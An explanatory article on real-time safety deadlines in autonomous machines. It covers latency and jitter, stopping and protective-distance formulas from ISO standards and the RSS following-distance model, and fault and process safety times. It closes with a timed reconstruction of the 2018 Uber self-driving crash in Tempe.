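# Real-time safety constraints in autonomous systems that can harm people or the environment

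## What a real-time safety constraint is

A real-time safety constraint is a requirement that a system respond to a dangerous situation within a stated time, because a later response would not prevent the harm. These constraints apply to machines that act on the physical world with little or no human help, such as self-driving cars, warehouse robots, aircraft autopilots and the controllers of chemical plants. The subject draws on control engineering, safety engineering and real-time computing (the branch of computer science that deals with deadlines), and machine learning now complicates all three.

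Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, when a person steps out of a doorway 1.2 metres ahead and stands still. (The figures are illustrative.) Once its brakes start to act, the robot needs a little under 0.6 metres to stop. If they start 0.3 seconds after the person appears, the robot has travelled 0.45 metres by then and stops just under 20 centimetres short of the person. If the same command comes half a second later, the brakes start at 0.8 seconds, when the robot has already covered the whole 1.2 metres and reaches the person at full speed. The software recognised the person and chose to brake in both cases, but the second command was wrong because it was late. The deadline is the latest moment at which braking can still avoid contact, here about 0.42 seconds after the person appears.

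### Bounded, which is different from fast

In *Real-Time Computing*, a 1994 survey, Shin and Ramanathan write that whether a computation is correct depends on both its logical result and when that result arrives. They use antilock brakes as an example. At regular intervals, a program reads the pressure on the brake pedal and the speed of each wheel, checks whether a wheel has locked, and if so moves the valves that release it. If the valves move too long after the wheel locks, the car is likely to spin, even if the program's calculation was right.

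A real-time system guarantees that a task finishes by a certain time. *Introduction to Real-time Systems* (Kay, 2016) explains this definition for developers of ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots. Many real-time systems also have to be fast, which is what the term means in everyday speech, but the definition doesn't require it. A plant controller that has ten seconds to close a valve and provably always closes it within nine is a real-time system, while a vision program that usually answers in 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds is not.

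Deadlines differ in what happens when they are missed. Shin and Ramanathan call a deadline hard if a miss can be catastrophic, firm if a late result is useless but the consequences are mild, and soft if a late result merely loses value over time. Kay gives an autopilot as an example of a system with hard deadlines and film-streaming software as one with soft deadlines, since lag annoys viewers but hurts nobody. For safety, the important distinction is between a miss that can cause harm (hard) and one that only lowers quality (soft). The same software can have either kind of deadline depending on where it is used. A robot's person detector has a hard deadline on a crowded pavement and arguably a soft one in an empty, fenced-off yard.

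The application sets an overall deadline, which is divided into shorter deadlines for each step. Shin and Ramanathan describe an air-defence system that must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detecting it. The system has to identify the missile within 0.2 seconds, engage an interceptor within 5 seconds of detection and launch it within half a second of engagement. Each of these limits is divided further among smaller pieces of software. The programmer of one of those pieces may see only a time limit in milliseconds, with no mention of the missile.

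Latency and jitter describe how a system performs against its deadline. Latency is the delay between a cause and its effect. End-to-end latency is the whole delay from an event in the world to the physical response of an actuator, such as a brake, motor or valve. Jitter is the variation in latency. Kay describes a simple test for one source of jitter, in which a program schedules wake-ups through the operating system at fixed intervals and records how late each one comes. Jitter can matter more than latency itself. If a robot always takes 0.3 seconds to respond, its designer can allow for that delay. A robot that takes anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 seconds may well be quicker most of the time, but its slowest responses still put the person in the doorway at risk.

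For this reason, an average response time cannot show that a system meets a hard deadline. Suppose the delivery robot processes ten images a second, and that out of every thousand responses, 999 take 100 milliseconds and one takes 900. The average is 100.8 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the time available, but the robot misses its deadline about once every 100 seconds. Usually nobody is stepping out of a doorway at that moment, so the fault could go unnoticed in a long trial.

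Designing for good average performance can even cause missed deadlines. Shin and Ramanathan work through a case in which two processors share six tasks, one of them due by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule completes all the work by time 26 but finishes the first of those two tasks late. Another takes until time 31 and meets both deadlines. A designer of brakes has to pick the second schedule, although a designer of office computers would pick the first. *Misconceptions About Real-Time Databases* (Stankovic, Son and Hansson, 1999) makes the same point with two jobs that need the same data. If the computer runs them in order of arrival, the first job finishes with time to spare, but the second, more urgent one misses its deadline. If it interrupts the first job to run the urgent one, both finish on time on the same hardware.

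The same conflict arises in hardware. *Worst-case performance for real-time systems* (Schoeberl, Jellum and colleagues, 2025) compares hypothetical processors running one program. The processor with the best average time is so complex that analysts can establish only a very loose upper limit on how long the program might take. A second processor is slower both on average and in its true worst case, but analysts can establish a tighter limit for it. Schoeberl and colleagues judge the second processor the better choice for a real-time system. Nobody knows the true worst case of a complex chip, so a designer has to rely on the limit that analysts can establish.

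A system that responds promptly can still violate a real-time constraint if its sensor readings are too old or were taken too far apart in time, and faster calculation fixes neither problem. Stankovic, Son and Hansson treat each reading as valid for a limited period. If a reading taken at time T stays valid for a period t, a fresh one has to replace it by T + t, or the system is using a value that may be useless or dangerous. Readings that are used together also have to come from about the same time. A controller that combines a reactor's current temperature with its pressure from a minute ago may be responding to a state the reactor was never in.

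### Harm, safe states and adversaries

Most of these systems fall under functional safety, an engineering discipline in which "harm" has a settled meaning. IEC (2022), the international standards body for electrical technology, defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and functional safety as the part of it that depends on a system or piece of equipment operating correctly. The risk is of physical injury or damage to people's health, whether direct or through damage to property or the environment. If a controller closes a valve late and solvent runs into a river, both a worker's burns and illness among people downstream count as harm. Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, also counts damage to property or the environment as harm in itself, even if no person is affected.

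When the harm is indirect, the injury may come days after the event, but the deadline is still the last moment when closing the valve would keep the solvent out of the river. A monitoring station that detects the pollution the next morning is hours too late.

Meeting a deadline usually means getting the machine into a safe state. FAME's *Safe state* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy for automated driving, follows the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 in defining this as an operating mode, in case of a failure, without an unreasonable level of risk. The delivery robot is normally safe standing still, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway may not be, and an aircraft in flight has no equivalent of standing still. Moving to a safe state can also cause harm. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that automatic emergency braking at the wrong moment can cause severe harm, so a system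 cannot ensure safety by stopping whenever it is uncertain.

Rueß and Burton also give the requirement a compact form. Let S be the set of situations known to be safe, and let EB(S) be the situations that can result when emergency braking starts from somewhere in S. Then braking is safe if

EB(S) ⊆ S,

that is, if braking from a situation inside the set never leads outside it. The formula contains no clock, but time comes in through the situations themselves. A robot 1.2 metres from a person and moving at 1.5 metres per second is inside the set. Half a second later, at the same speed, it is 0.45 metres away and outside it, because it can no longer stop in the distance left. A proof about the braking manoeuvre is then of no use, since the manoeuvre began too late for the proof to apply.

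The causes of delay described so far have been accidents, such as an overloaded processor or an unlucky order of tasks. Safety engineering deals with accidents, whereas security deals with people who want the system to fail. The two fields use different methods because a safety engineer can estimate how often a random fault will coincide with a person in a doorway, but an attacker can wait for the person. The same deadline applies to both, because the robot needs the same distance to stop whether a software fault or an intruder delayed the command. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats attacks on connected systems as a source of safety risk, and warns that defences that help in deterministic systems, such as redundancy, will need adapting for systems that use machine learning.

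### From sensor to actuator

To detect the person and brake, the robot runs a loop that repeats many times a second. Its sensors, perhaps a camera and a laser scanner, take measurements. Perception turns the measurements into a description of the surroundings, such as "person, 1.2 metres ahead, not moving". Planning decides how the robot should respond. Control converts that decision into exact commands, such as how much braking force to apply to each wheel, and the actuators carry them out. Every stage takes time, so a delay in one leaves less time for those after it. Errors also carry forward. If perception misses the person, the robot will drive into them even if planning and control work correctly and on time.

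Some of these stages contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules. Rueß and Burton place them mainly in perception, where neural networks are common, and describe planning as mostly conventional software with some learned strategies. They note an exception, an experimental self-driving system from the chipmaker Nvidia in which learning covered the whole path from sensing to control. The National Academies report that reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, can also find highly effective controllers for complicated machines, but that these controllers may become unstable and cause crashes.

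A neural network is a long calculation built from simple steps. Each step multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the result to later steps. In a camera-based detector, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels, and the output might be a score for "person". A training program sets the weights. It runs the network on many images that people have labelled, compares the scores with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until the scores are good enough.

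The program that runs the network is often short and easy to read, but it describes only the arithmetic, and much the same code could detect pedestrians or sort photographs of dogs. The weights determine which task the network performs. There may be millions of them, and no single one has a meaning that an inspector could check. By contrast, an engineer can read a written rule such as "brake if anything is closer than 1.2 metres", argue with it and work out how it applies to a case that nobody has tried. To find out what the network will do in such a case, the engineer mostly has to test it.

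The National Academies attribute the difficulty to incomplete specification. The training data define what the component is supposed to do, but they can never include every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on the assumption that the network will behave sensibly on inputs that fall between its training examples. Sometimes the network has learned something other than what was intended, and the report mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Rueß and Burton add that training is partly a random search, so a network may get even its training examples wrong, and that a tiny change to an input can change the answer.

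Mathematical proof is of limited help in verifying learned perception. It is hard even to define, in terms of pixels, what it means for an image to contain a car. Some methods can prove that certain small changes to an image will not alter a network's answer, but according to the National Academies, they cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks. Verification therefore has to rely on testing. The National Academies also conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers have to plan for that.

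One way to plan for it is to take more time. In an example from the same report, a vehicle's vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, so the vehicle slows down and moves closer until it can. The robot in front of the doorway cannot do this, because its 0.42 seconds must cover braking, any second look, and any work by a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation.

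Sources disagree on how much of established safety engineering still applies given this combination. Rueß and Burton argue that the traditional approach relies on a human who can take over, behaviour regular enough to test, and a well-defined setting, and that learning systems in open environments undermine all three. They also say that many of their claims still need to be substantiated or disproved. The doorway example strongly supports at least their first point, because no remote operator could understand the scene and take over in under half a second. The National Academies keep the established engineering process and ask how each of its phases has to change. If a learned component cannot be fully verified in advance, and there is little time to check it once the machine is moving, engineers and regulators have to decide what they can reasonably require of the system around it.

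## How the hazard sets the deadline

The delivery robot's speed, brakes and distance from the doorway gave it about 0.42 seconds to respond. A faster computer might help the robot meet that deadline but would not change the deadline. For a car, a robot arm or a chemical tank, physics and the surroundings also determine how much time is available, and engineers have to make the sensors, software and actuators respond within that time. If these are too slow, engineers can speed them up or change the hazard, for example by slowing the machine down.

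### Stopping distance

Until its brakes begin to act, a vehicle keeps moving at its original speed v. If the end-to-end latency is L, it covers a distance vL in that time. Once the brakes act with a steady deceleration a, the vehicle takes a time v/a to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, so it travels v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

d = vL + v²/(2a).

Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, use this formula to argue that accuracy alone cannot make a neural-network driver safe. The network computes each command from measurements taken L seconds before the command takes effect, and the car travels vL metres in that time.

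At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² (hard braking on a dry road) needs 13.8 metres to stop after the brakes engage. Every 100 milliseconds of latency adds about 1.4 metres. Rearranging the formula gives the deadline for stopping short of someone who appears at a distance D:

L_max = D/v − v/(2a).

If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the car must start braking within 0.45 seconds to stop in time. At 15 metres it has 0.09 seconds. At 13 metres the available time is negative, so the car would hit the pedestrian even if its computer responded instantly.

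If the brakes engage a quarter of a second after the deadline in the 20-metre case, the car reaches the pedestrian at about 25 km/h. Slowing down beforehand helps more than most improvements to the software could. At 30 km/h the same car has 1.8 seconds to respond to the same pedestrian, four times as long, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², a car doing 50 km/h needs 24 metres to brake, so it could not stop in time even if it braked immediately. A buyer therefore learns little about safety from a supplier's claim that a detector "responds within 200 milliseconds" without also knowing the car's speed, its braking and the distance at which the detector picks up people.

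### Protective distances around machinery

In a factory, the dangerous machine often stays in one place and the person walks towards it. The designer can't choose when someone will approach, but can choose where to put the detector. A common one is a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the machine when somebody breaks a beam. The traditional formula for its distance from the hazard is

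S = K·T + C,

where K is the person's approach speed, T is the total response time and C is an allowance for how far a hand can reach past the beams before the curtain responds. ISO (2024), the International Organization for Standardization, defines T in its standard ISO 13855 as running from the moment the sensor is triggered until the intended reduction in risk. For a machine that has to stop, T therefore includes the stopping time as well as the computing time. At a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, a detector that takes 0.2 seconds longer needs 0.32 metres more clearance.

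Suppose T is 0.3 seconds and the curtain can detect objects 30 millimetres across. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the allowance as C = 8(d − 14) millimetres, where d is the detection size in millimetres, so C is 128 millimetres. For a reaching hand, K is 2 metres per second, so S is 728 millimetres. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, the designer may use walking speed instead if this result exceeds 500 millimetres, as long as the final distance is at least 500 millimetres. Here, using walking speed reduces S to 608 millimetres.

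The notation changed in the third edition of ISO 13855, which the sensor maker SICK's *From theory to safe implementation* (2025) dates to 21 November 2024. The formula is now S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. The trade publication Controls, Drives & Automation explains that D_DS is the old C, which designers now work out from how far someone can reach over, through or under the beams. Pilz describes Z as a supplement for factors such as measurement uncertainty and weakening brakes. ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot cells, came out three months after the third edition but still listed the 2010 edition of ISO 13855 as the binding reference (ISO, 2025). Both versions of the formula contain K × T, so a given delay adds the same distance to the required clearance in each.

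The constants in ISO 13855 assume that people are at least 14 years old and are not running, jumping or falling. ISO justifies the speeds as proven in practical experience, which is reasonable for workplaces where adults mostly walk. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.3 seconds, while the formula allows 0.48 metres, based on walking speed. ISO 10218-2 also excludes places open to the public, so neither standard provides a ready-made distance for a delivery robot on a pavement with children around.

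Measuring T is also harder for software than for brakes. Pilz says that designers who measure T use the highest of ten readings. Ten may be enough for a mechanical brake that behaves much the same each time. But if one software response in a thousand is dangerously slow, as in the delivery robot's trial, ten readings will miss the problem about 99% of the time.

### When the person and the robot both move

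Many newer robots work without fences. In speed-and-separation monitoring, the robot tracks how far away the nearest person is, and slows down or stops before the gap falls below a protective distance. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, trace how the 2025 revision of the robot standards absorbed earlier guidance on this method, ISO/TS 15066. The calculation now belongs to Annex L of ISO 10218-2, a binding part of the standard. Its main terms are

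S_p = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

The person approaches at v_h during the robot's reaction time T_r and stopping time T_s. The robot moves towards the person at v_r while it reacts, then covers a further distance S_s while stopping. C again allows for reach, and the two Z terms allow for uncertainty about where the person and the robot are.

*Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives realistic values for a small robot arm: a speed of 0.8 metres per second for the person and 0.3 for the robot, a reaction time of 0.08 seconds, a stopping time of 0.15 seconds, a reach allowance of 0.08 metres, and 0.02 metres for each uncertainty. If the arm slows evenly, the protective distance is about 0.35 metres. An extra 100 milliseconds of reaction time adds 0.11 metres, because the person and the arm both keep moving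 during the delay. The researchers chose 0.8 metres per second to suit a small workspace. At ISO's walking speed, the protective distance is about 0.53 metres without the added delay.

The assumed human speed matters just as much for a robot on wheels. Aniculaesei, Arnsberger and colleagues (2016), in *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments*, modelled a service robot with an obstacle coming towards it. To decide when to brake, the robot added its own braking distance, the distance the obstacle could cover while the robot braked, and a buffer for position data that arrived one step late. They verified that the robot stopped in time if the obstacle moved no faster than assumed. If the obstacle was faster, the robot braked too late, even though its software worked as verified.

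*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) points out that people walk into a large protective zone more often, and each intrusion stops the robot. With a smaller zone, the robot has to brake harder to keep working at the same speed. The system in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) recalculated the zone every 0.1 seconds so that it shrank when the robot slowed down, but production still took 11% longer than it would have without safety interventions. Shortening the response time is one of the few changes that can reduce both the required distance and the number of stops.

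Some machines have no dependable stopping time to put into the formula. In the humanoid study, stopping time depends on the balancing software and on where the robot is in its stride when it has to stop. The humanoid can also walk towards the light curtain, so its speed adds to the person's. The researchers could only use the longest stopping time they had measured, and they don't claim the resulting distance is certified.

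### Following distance on the road

A car also has to keep a gap from the vehicle in front, which may brake at any moment. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical model of safe driving called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. Its minimum following distance, as Hoffmann, Fröhlich and colleagues (2026), in *Safe and Protected*, set it out with slightly different symbols, is

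d_min = max{0, v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)}.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and the response time ρ (rho) is the time from when the front car starts braking until the rear car does. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at its maximum rate a throughout ρ, reaching v_r + a·ρ, and then brakes at b_min, the least braking it is guaranteed to apply. It also assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. Subtracting the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's gives the gap they need, d_min. Under the resulting rule, described in Mobileye's *RSS Explained*, once the gap falls below d_min, the automated car brakes until the gap is safe again.

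Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 km/h, the rear car could accelerate at 2 m/s² and brakes at 7 m/s², and the front car might brake at 9 m/s². The distance then grows with the response time as follows.

| Response time ρ | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.9 m |
| 0.5 s | 12.3 m |
| 1.0 s | 22.2 m |
| 2.0 s | 43.9 m |

As the response delay grows from half a second to one second, each extra 100 milliseconds adds about 2 metres to the following distance needed, compared with 1.4 metres in the simple stopping formula. The increase is larger because the rear car may be speeding up during the delay, so it travels farther and then has to brake from a higher speed. For comparison, Mobileye notes that instructors teach new drivers to leave a gap of two to three seconds, which is 28 to 42 metres at this speed.

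In an automated car, the response time ρ has to be at least as long as the worst end-to-end latency. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) examines cars that run some of their driving software outside the vehicle. For these cars, ρ also has to cover the network delay.

The mathematics has been checked closely. *Minimum safe distance* (Braun, 2018) corrected a small error that an engineer at another company had spotted in the original derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that cars following the RSS model do not collide in the direction of travel. That is strong evidence about the model, but it applies to a real car only if the car's speeds, brakes and response time match the values in the formula.

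Road grip is one obvious reason they can differ. *VLM-CASE* (2026) ties the assumed braking to the road surface and adds a margin for poor visibility, because fog makes a hazard's position less certain even though it doesn't lengthen the braking distance. Hoffmann and colleagues object that standard RSS uses fixed limits for braking and acceleration and doesn't account for faults in perception or the brakes.

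Earlier work describes a case where the formula falls short, when the rear car can brake harder than the front one. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car holds its speed for one second, then brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car needs 45 metres to stop and the front car needs 50, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. Yet the rear car gains 4 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if the initial gap were less than 4 metres.

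In ordinary traffic, the more common complaint is that the required distance is too long. *ScenePilot* (2026) attributes this to the response time and the cautious braking limits, which can require more room than a near miss needs. The safest way for a designer to shorten the distance is to reduce the worst-case response time. Assuming better brakes also shortens the calculated distance, but is dangerous if the real brakes are weaker than assumed.

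### When the fault is inside the machine

The deadlines so far began with something in the outside world, such as a person stepping out. Others begin with a fault in the machine. The road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 uses the term fault-tolerant time interval for the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The machine has to detect the fault and reach a safe state within it:

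detection time + reaction time < fault-tolerant time interval.

Suppose the delivery robot is waiting half a metre from a kerb when a fault in its motor controller makes it accelerate towards the road at 1 m/s². If nothing stops it, it crosses the kerb after one second, so the interval is one second. (The figures are again illustrative.) A monitor compares the motor's speed with the commanded speed every 100 milliseconds and raises an alarm after three mismatches in a row. One possible budget for that second is as follows.

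| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next check after the fault | up to 100 ms |
| Two more bad readings | 200 ms |
| Decide to stop and send the command | 50 ms |
| Engage the brakes | 100 ms |
| Slow to a standstill at 2 m/s² | 225 ms |
| Total | 675 ms |
| Left over | 325 ms |

Detection takes up to 300 milliseconds because the designer requires three bad readings, since a single one may be a measurement error. Reaction takes another 375 milliseconds, and the robot stops after rolling about 15 centimetres. If the monitor checked only every 250 milliseconds, detection could take 750. The robot would also be moving faster when the brakes engaged, so braking would take longer. The robot would then take 1.35 seconds in total to stop and would end up in the road.

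The interval depends on both the fault and the robot's position. If the robot were two metres from the kerb, the same fault would take two seconds to bring it to the road. A designer who sets one time budget for all situations has to use the shortest interval possible anywhere the robot is allowed to operate, or keep the robot further from the kerb.

Learned components fit this scheme awkwardly, because a neural network can miss a pedestrian while working exactly as its developers built it, so there may be no fault for a self-test to find. A second sensor or a monitor meant to catch the mistake still has to do so within the time that the distance to the pedestrian allows.

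### Minutes instead of milliseconds

In a process plant, the equivalent of the fault-tolerant time interval is the process safety time, which is the time from a failure to the hazardous event if the protective function does not act. ISO 13855 does not cover hazards from emissions such as fluids and fumes, so engineers have to work out the time from the process itself.

If a valve sticks open and solvent flows at 2 cubic metres a minute into a tank with 20 cubic metres of free volume, the tank overflows in 10 minutes. This is its process safety time. A common rule allows the protective function half of that, 5 minutes, and leaves the rest as a margin for errors in the estimate and for equipment that acts more slowly than expected.

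This budget also determines where the level sensor goes. Like the light curtain, it has to be far enough from the hazard to leave time for the system to respond. Suppose the shut-off valve takes 60 seconds to close and the sensor and controller together take 10. To have the valve closed 5 minutes after the failure, the level has to reach the sensor within 3 minutes 50 seconds, by which time 7.7 cubic metres have flowed in and about 12.3 remain free. A sensor near the top of the tank would respond too late to meet the rule, however fast its electronics were.

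Different harms from the same spill can have different deadlines. A worker standing beside the tank is in danger as soon as it overflows. If a wall around the tank can hold another 40 cubic metres, the solvent takes a further 20 minutes to get past it and flow towards the river. The plant then has 30 minutes to prevent pollution of the river, but still only 10 minutes to protect the worker.

The tank fills at a steady rate, which makes the calculation easy. A self-heating chemical reaction can speed up as it gets hotter, so dividing the remaining temperature rise by the current rate of heating would overestimate the time left.

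### What each deadline leaves room for

A deadline of tens of milliseconds is too short for a human to help and leaves little time for anything except a response prepared in advance. The car that had 0.09 seconds to respond to a pedestrian 15 metres away could not wait for the next image from a camera that takes ten a second. It would need a faster sensor and a simple, direct route to the brakes, or to have slowed down earlier.

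In a second or two, an autonomous system can take several camera images, compare them with data from another sensor and perhaps switch to a simpler fallback controller. A driver who is already watching the road may be able to brake in that time, but a driver looking at a phone or a remote operator faced with an unfamiliar video feed probably can't. If a design relies on a human backup, the time that person needs to notice, understand and act has to fit within the same deadline.

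When there are minutes to respond, a person can be part of the protection. Suppose an alarm sounds one minute after the tank's inlet valve sticks. The operator takes one minute to notice the alarm, two to work out the cause, and three to reach a hand valve and close it. The flow stops after 7 minutes, which is soon enough to prevent the overflow but too late to meet the 5-minute rule, so the plant still needs an automatic shut-off. If the inflow were twice as fast, the tank would overflow after 5 minutes, while the operator was still on the way to the valve.

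## How learned components cause harm when time is short

The delivery robot had about 0.42 seconds to start braking for the person in the doorway. If its camera takes ten images a second, the learned component that detects people gets four or five images in that time. The more slowly it processes them, or the more of them it misinterprets, the less time the robot has left to plan and brake.

The worst outcome is that the detector misses the person in every image. The robot then never starts to respond, and nothing inside it indicates that a deadline has passed. Extra images of the same person in the same doorway are nearly identical, so whatever hid the person in the first will probably hide them in the rest. If misses were independent, a detector that finds a person in 90% of single images would miss four times in a row only once in 10,000 attempts, but with nearly identical images it will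 do so more often. When NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, investigated Waymo's driverless cars in 2024, the incidents included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles. Closed gates and parked vehicles are stationary, so a slightly faster computer would probably not have prevented those collisions, whichever part of the software was at fault.

The detector may also recognise the person late, perhaps because only an arm and a shoulder are visible at first. Each further image takes another 100 milliseconds to arrive, and the robot travels 15 centimetres in that time. If the detector recognises the person only in the fourth image, and the network takes 50 milliseconds to process it, at least 350 milliseconds have passed. That leaves at most 70 milliseconds for planning and the brakes.

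A detector that keeps changing its label for the same object can be just as harmful. Predicting where a person will be takes at least two camera images, because a single position doesn't show speed. Suppose the detector labels the person "pedestrian" in one image and "unknown object" in the next, and the tracking software treats each new label as a new object. The speed estimate then restarts with each change, so the robot reaches its deadline without a usable prediction even though the detector has labeled every image.

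Old data make the remaining time look longer than it is. If images queue up and the planner works from one that is 0.3 seconds old, it will calculate that 0.42 seconds remain when only 0.12 remain. Software can correct for this if it has the age of the data and the person keeps moving steadily. A network that receives images without timestamps has no basis for the correction.

Finally, a network can give a false answer a high confidence score. If the detector labels the person a shadow with a score of 0.98, nothing prompts the robot to slow down or look again, and it wastes whatever time it had. Extra time may not help with this kind of error. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a school district in Austin, Texas, documented a driverless car that stopped briefly for a school bus and then drove on while a student was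 crossing. The car had already stopped, so it was not short of time, but nobody has shown publicly whether a learned component or a written rule caused the error.

Needless emergency braking can cause harm, so engineers may make the software wait for confirmation of a hazard before it brakes. The software then also waits when someone really is in the car's path. Uber's engineers had built in such a delay before the fatal crash involving one of the company's self-driving cars.

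### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The road was dry and had street lighting, but there was no crosswalk where she crossed. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board.

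When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43 mph, or about 19.3 metres per second. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². By the stopping-distance formula, the deadline to start braking was v/(2a), or about 1.4 seconds, before the car would otherwise reach the person. The table compares this deadline with the NTSB's timeline. A negative number in the last column means the car could no longer stop before reaching the person.

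| Time before impact | Label | Predicted path | Time left to begin a full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | vehicle | none | 4.2 s |
| 5.2 s | other | stationary | 3.8 s |
| 4.2 s | vehicle | stationary | 2.8 s |
| 3.9 s | vehicle | along the next lane | 2.5 s |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 2.4 to 1.3 s |
| 2.6 s | bicycle | stationary | 1.2 s |
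| 2.5 s | bicycle | along the next lane | 1.1 s |
| 1.5 s | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane | 0.1 s |
| 1.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | −0.2 s |
| 0.2 s | bicycle | in the car's lane | −1.2 s |

The car's sensors detected the woman more than four seconds before the deadline for braking. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 74 metres away and needed less than 30 metres to stop. It didn't brake then because it had not yet predicted that she would be in its path.

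Two features of the software explain those predictions. The design did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed. When it labelled her a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, it assumed she would travel along the lane she was in. When it labelled her "other", it assumed she would stay where she was. She was in fact walking steadily towards the car's lane.

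The NTSB does not describe how the classifier worked, although classifiers of this type are usually learned. Uber's engineers, however, chose the rule that discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions when her label changed. The unstable label need not have been fatal, because a tracker that kept her last few positions could have shown something moving towards the car's lane, whatever its label. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes.

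At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software placed her partly in the car's lane for the first time. It again assumed she would stay still and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds she had moved far enough to make that plan impossible. During that time, the car also passed the last point at which it could have stopped by braking at Uber's limit.

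The permitted braking could not resolve the emergency, and the software now began what Uber called action suppression. It held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began. NTSB's 2018 preliminary report gave 1.3 seconds before impact as the time when the software recognised the need for emergency braking, so older accounts of the crash use that figure. The final report changed it to 1.2 seconds.

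When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. Uber had designed the system to brake as hard as permitted only if this could prevent a collision, not if it could only make the collision less severe. The car therefore sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, but this may not have started before the operator touched the steering wheel, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The effect of the one-second suppression of braking can be estimated from the NTSB's speed readings. The car was about 22 metres from the point of impact 1.2 seconds before the collision. Full braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have reduced the impact speed to between 17 and 18 mph and delayed the car's arrival by about 0.4 seconds, enough time for someone walking to cover another half metre.

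That estimate assumes that the brakes reach full force immediately, but Uber's software also limited jerk, the rate at which braking builds up, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking, which was more time than remained before impact. With both limits, braking without the one-second delay would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. To stop completely under the jerk limit, the car would have had to start braking a little over 2 seconds before impact, rather than 1.4 seconds. Removing the delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also let the brakes act faster.

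Police calculated that the car could have braked harder on that road, at an average of 0.92 g, or about 9 m/s². If the brakes had worked at full strength from 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could have stopped in just under 21 metres, barely short of the woman. A braking delay of a tenth of a second would have used up that margin. Uber's choices about comfort and false alarms meant that the car in Tempe had to respond earlier than its physical braking limit required.

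The Volvo had factory-installed emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began braking at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse. The results still suggest that a simpler system that was allowed to brake could have done much better than Uber's more elaborate one, which was not.

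The operator was Uber's remaining protection. About 6 seconds before impact, she looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up again about 1 second before impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, among other factors.

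The timeline gives good reason to look for causes other than the operator. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to help even an attentive operator, so the design depended on her noticing the danger unaided. Her car had been on public roads for almost 39 minutes before the crash, and she had looked down for about a third of the time it was moving. Uber could have checked recordings of its operators for this behaviour but rarely did.

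Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times without revealing the problem. A car could complete thousands of trips without encountering someone crossing in the dark at the wrong moment.

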